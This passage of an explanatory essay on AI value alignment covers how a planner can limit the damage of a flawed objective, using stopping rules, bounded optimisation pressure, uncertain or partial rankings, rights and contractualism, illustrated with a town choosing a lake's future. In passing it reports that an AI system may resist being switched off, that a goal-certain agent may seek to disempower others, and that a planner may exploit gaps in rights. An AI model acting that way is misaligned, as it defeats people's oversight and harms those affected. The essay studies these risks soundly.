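If the planner can't get its objective right, it can pursue it less hard. Neth describes a strategy called "chill optimization". The planner chooses the best proxy it can find and starts to maximise it. If true utility begins to fall, the planner stops, looks for a better proxy and starts again.

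Neth's strategy only requires the planner to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. But it may never reach the best state, and it won't bring any improvement if true utility falls from the start. A method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can reach the best state by repeatedly switching the proxy to whichever features currently matter most and least. However, the planner has to measure how each feature affects true utility, and a planner that could do that would hardly need a proxy.

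Neth thinks the strategy is plausible for public policy but has several doubts about it. Harm may be hard to detect, or may appear only years later. If things get worse, the cause may be a natural disaster or an opponent, and the planner may even be helping. Institutions may have legal reasons to continue with a failing policy, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

When agents disagree, the planner also has to know whose sense of "worse" counts. Suppose it gradually turns mixed use into the resort, steadily lowering Chloe's and Ana's scores and raising Ben's. The opposite change would reverse these effects.

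| The planner stops if this falls | Mixed use to resort | Resort to mixed use |
|---|---|---|
| Any resident's score | Stops | Stops |
| The scores of a majority | Stops | Continues |
| The plain sum | Stops | Continues |
| The sum with Ben counted twice | Continues | Stops |

Giving every resident a veto, which seems the safest test, would keep the lake in whichever of the four states it started in, because the residents disagree about every pair. If that state were the resort, Ben could veto the changes Chloe wants. Any other test requires deciding whose losses can be outweighed. The stopping rule can limit the damage a bad objective does, but it requires the same decision.

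### How much pressure is safe?

The planner could also limit its optimisation from the start. Marklund and colleagues analyse this approach in their Theorem 3, or Goldilocks' Law. Their planner chooses each plan with some probability. Let P be its set of probabilities, and let P₀ be the probabilities of someone who has no information and picks at random among the plans that look best in advance. The planner chooses P to maximise

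λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where D measures how far P departs from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is close to 0, the planner chooses almost at random among those plans. As λ grows, it follows the proxy more closely. For example, suppose two plans look equally good in advance, and the proxy scores them 1 and 0. With natural logarithms, the planner picks the higher-scoring plan about 73 percent of the time when λ is 1 and over 99 percent of the time when λ is 5.

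The theorem guarantees that, for any nonzero limit on the proxy's information about the designer's true reward, some proxy within the limit and some λ let the planner do better on average than the best plan chosen without information. It requires only that there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and that some of the plans that looked equally good in advance may turn out better than others.

The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not how to find them, and testing ever higher values of λ could be dangerous. Marklund and colleagues also warn that a planner with limited capabilities produces less value. They suggest studying planners that keep learning what the designer wants, for instance by asking when unsure.

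The theorem measures improvement by one designer's reward. If Ana is the designer, a carefully limited planner could do better than an uninformed one by her evaluation and worse by Chloe's. Optimising less strongly probably limits how much worse the planner makes things for Chloe, but it gives the planner no reason to make them better for her.

### An objective that admits doubt

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of states. The argument starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that together rank states in a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build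 a system that rejects one of these principles while people still disagree about which to give up.

One alternative is a *partial order*, which can leave two states unranked. Eckersley proves that leaving one comparison open isn't enough to resolve a circular ranking. For example, the residents' majority votes rank the protected lake above the resort, the resort above the fish farm, and the fish farm above the protected lake. If the planner accepts the first two results, it has to rank the protected lake above the fish farm, which contradicts the third result rather than leaving that comparison open. The planner therefore has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

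The other option is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking of the three states contradicts at least one of the three majority results, so the probabilities of contradicting each result must add up to at least 1. At least one result therefore has a one-third or greater chance of being contradicted. For a circle of n comparisons, that minimum is 1/n.

Eckersley suggests that a planner with doubts could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and concedes that none of these is ideal. If the planner can assign probabilities, it could choose the option most likely to be best when that option leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. But doing nothing favours people who like things as they are, and asking for supervision gives power to the person who answers.

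Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of its open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in its way. An agent with uncertain goals would do so only if the others threatened a wide range of possible goals. The appeal of these conjectures depends partly on a comparison with totalitarian politics. Whether uncertainty restrains a planner would depend on how the planner acts on it. If the planner gives each possible evaluation a probability and maximises the expected score, the probabilities become weights in a sum, which it can optimise as hard as any other.

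Treating disagreement as doubt also works better for conflicting judgements than for conflicting interests. The planner can be certain that the resort is better for Ben and worse for Chloe, and it can't represent that conflict as a probability without treating one of them as possibly mistaken.

### Rights as limits on the planner

Another approach gives each person some choices that the planner may not overrule, however much that would raise the combined score. If Ben's family has a right to the shore the council promised them, the planner may not take that shore to protect the lake. It can still choose the remaining state with the highest combined score, which is mixed use at 17. This right protects Ben even if the planner has given him the wrong weight.

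Sen proved in 1970 that such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, since he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

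1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He prefers that nobody does, so that state ranks above the one in which he reads it.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own business. He prefers to read it, so that state ranks above the one in which nobody does.
3. The state in which Lewd reads the book must therefore rank above the one in which Prude reads it.
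4. But both men prefer that Prude reads it, so the Pareto principle requires the opposite.

Giving each man control over a single pair of states is therefore enough to cause the conflict. Sen took this as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle. The two men agree partly because each wants to control what the other reads, and a planner might reasonably ignore such wishes.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights shouldn't be part of the ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, and the social ranking is used only to choose among the options that remain. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. They could sign a contract requiring Prude to read the book and Lewd not to, but somebody would have to check that Prude read it.

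Rights therefore have a drawback that everyone affected may recognise. They also protect only what somebody thought to include. If Chloe has a right to no hotel within 50 metres of her house, a planner trying hard to attract guests may build one 51 metres away. Adding rights closes some of these gaps but leaves the planner fewer ways to help anyone.

### Agreeing on rules

Contractualists offer a way to decide which limits people should have. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Scanlon compares objections to a proposed rule one person at a time, so many small objections don't add up to a large one.

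Contractualists assess rules rather than single outcomes, but the lake scores can roughly illustrate the comparison. Suppose a resident's complaint about a state is the gap between the score they give it and the highest score they give any state. The largest complaint is 10 under the protected lake, the resort and the fish farm, and 5 under mixed use. The approach can also explain why Oregon's commissioners put appendicitis ahead of dental caps. However many caps the money could buy, no single person with an exposed tooth has as serious a complaint as someone who will die without an operation.

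Contractualism's refusal to add up complaints is also its main difficulty. If the council can save either one swimmer or five others from drowning, each of the six has an equally serious complaint about being left to drown. Most people think the council should save the five, so contractualists need some way to consider how many people are affected without adding up their complaints. They also need a standard for which objections are reasonable, and the residents may disagree about that too.

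In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people need to agree even on what reasonable people would accept. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would come to share the same ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have, so designers of AI systems should ask "How can we live together?" instead of looking for one set of human values.

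Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which can work even while people disagree about what is good. Somebody may obey a judge's ruling because the procedure seems legitimate, because the state would enforce it, or out of habit. They therefore want AI systems to follow the norms of the setting they are in, and want communities to be able to adapt those norms. They also propose that the norms keep changing and that several centres of authority share control.

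This could work well for many decisions about the lake. One bay could ban engines while another allowed them, and each neighbourhood could set its own rules for noise. But dirty water flows from one bay to the next, and the town can't both protect the whole lake and build a resort on it. Leibo and colleagues recognise that groups often impose their norms on outsiders, and they rely on institutions to manage the resulting conflicts. Their emphasis on stability is also a problem, because a town may be peaceful only because Chloe has given up complaining or the majority in her neighbourhood silences her. Leibo and colleagues accept some wider norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but defend them as practical ways to protect coexistence, not as timeless truths.

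### Can results justify the rules?

A consequentialist can accept all these limits because they tend to produce better results. Planners make mistakes about what people want, powerful people abuse exceptions, and residents can plan their lives better if they know what the council won't do. John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty in the nineteenth century while treating utility as the final test of every ethical question. Leibo and colleagues also appeal to results, arguing that imposing one set of values through AI would provoke resistance and damage institutions.

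Critics answer that such a right seems to last only as long as the planner thinks it useful. A planner that expects a better result from breaking the rule once has a consequentialist reason to break it. The consequentialist can reply that the planner's expectation could be wrong, and that a planner under pressure to raise its score is especially likely to find mistaken reasons for exceptions. This supports making the limits very hard to override, though it doesn't make them absolute.

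Anyone who gives this reply also has to specify whose evaluation determines which results are better. Nearly everyone wants to avoid violent conflict, so a rule that prevents it can be justified by almost anyone's evaluation. Ben's right to the shore is harder to justify. Respecting it lowers the plain sum from 18 to 17, so a council that judges results by that sum would need some further benefit, such as greater trust in its promises. The right is worth 5 points by Ben's own evaluation. If the council instead judges results by the lowest score, it needs no further benefit, because respecting the right raises that score from 0 to 5.
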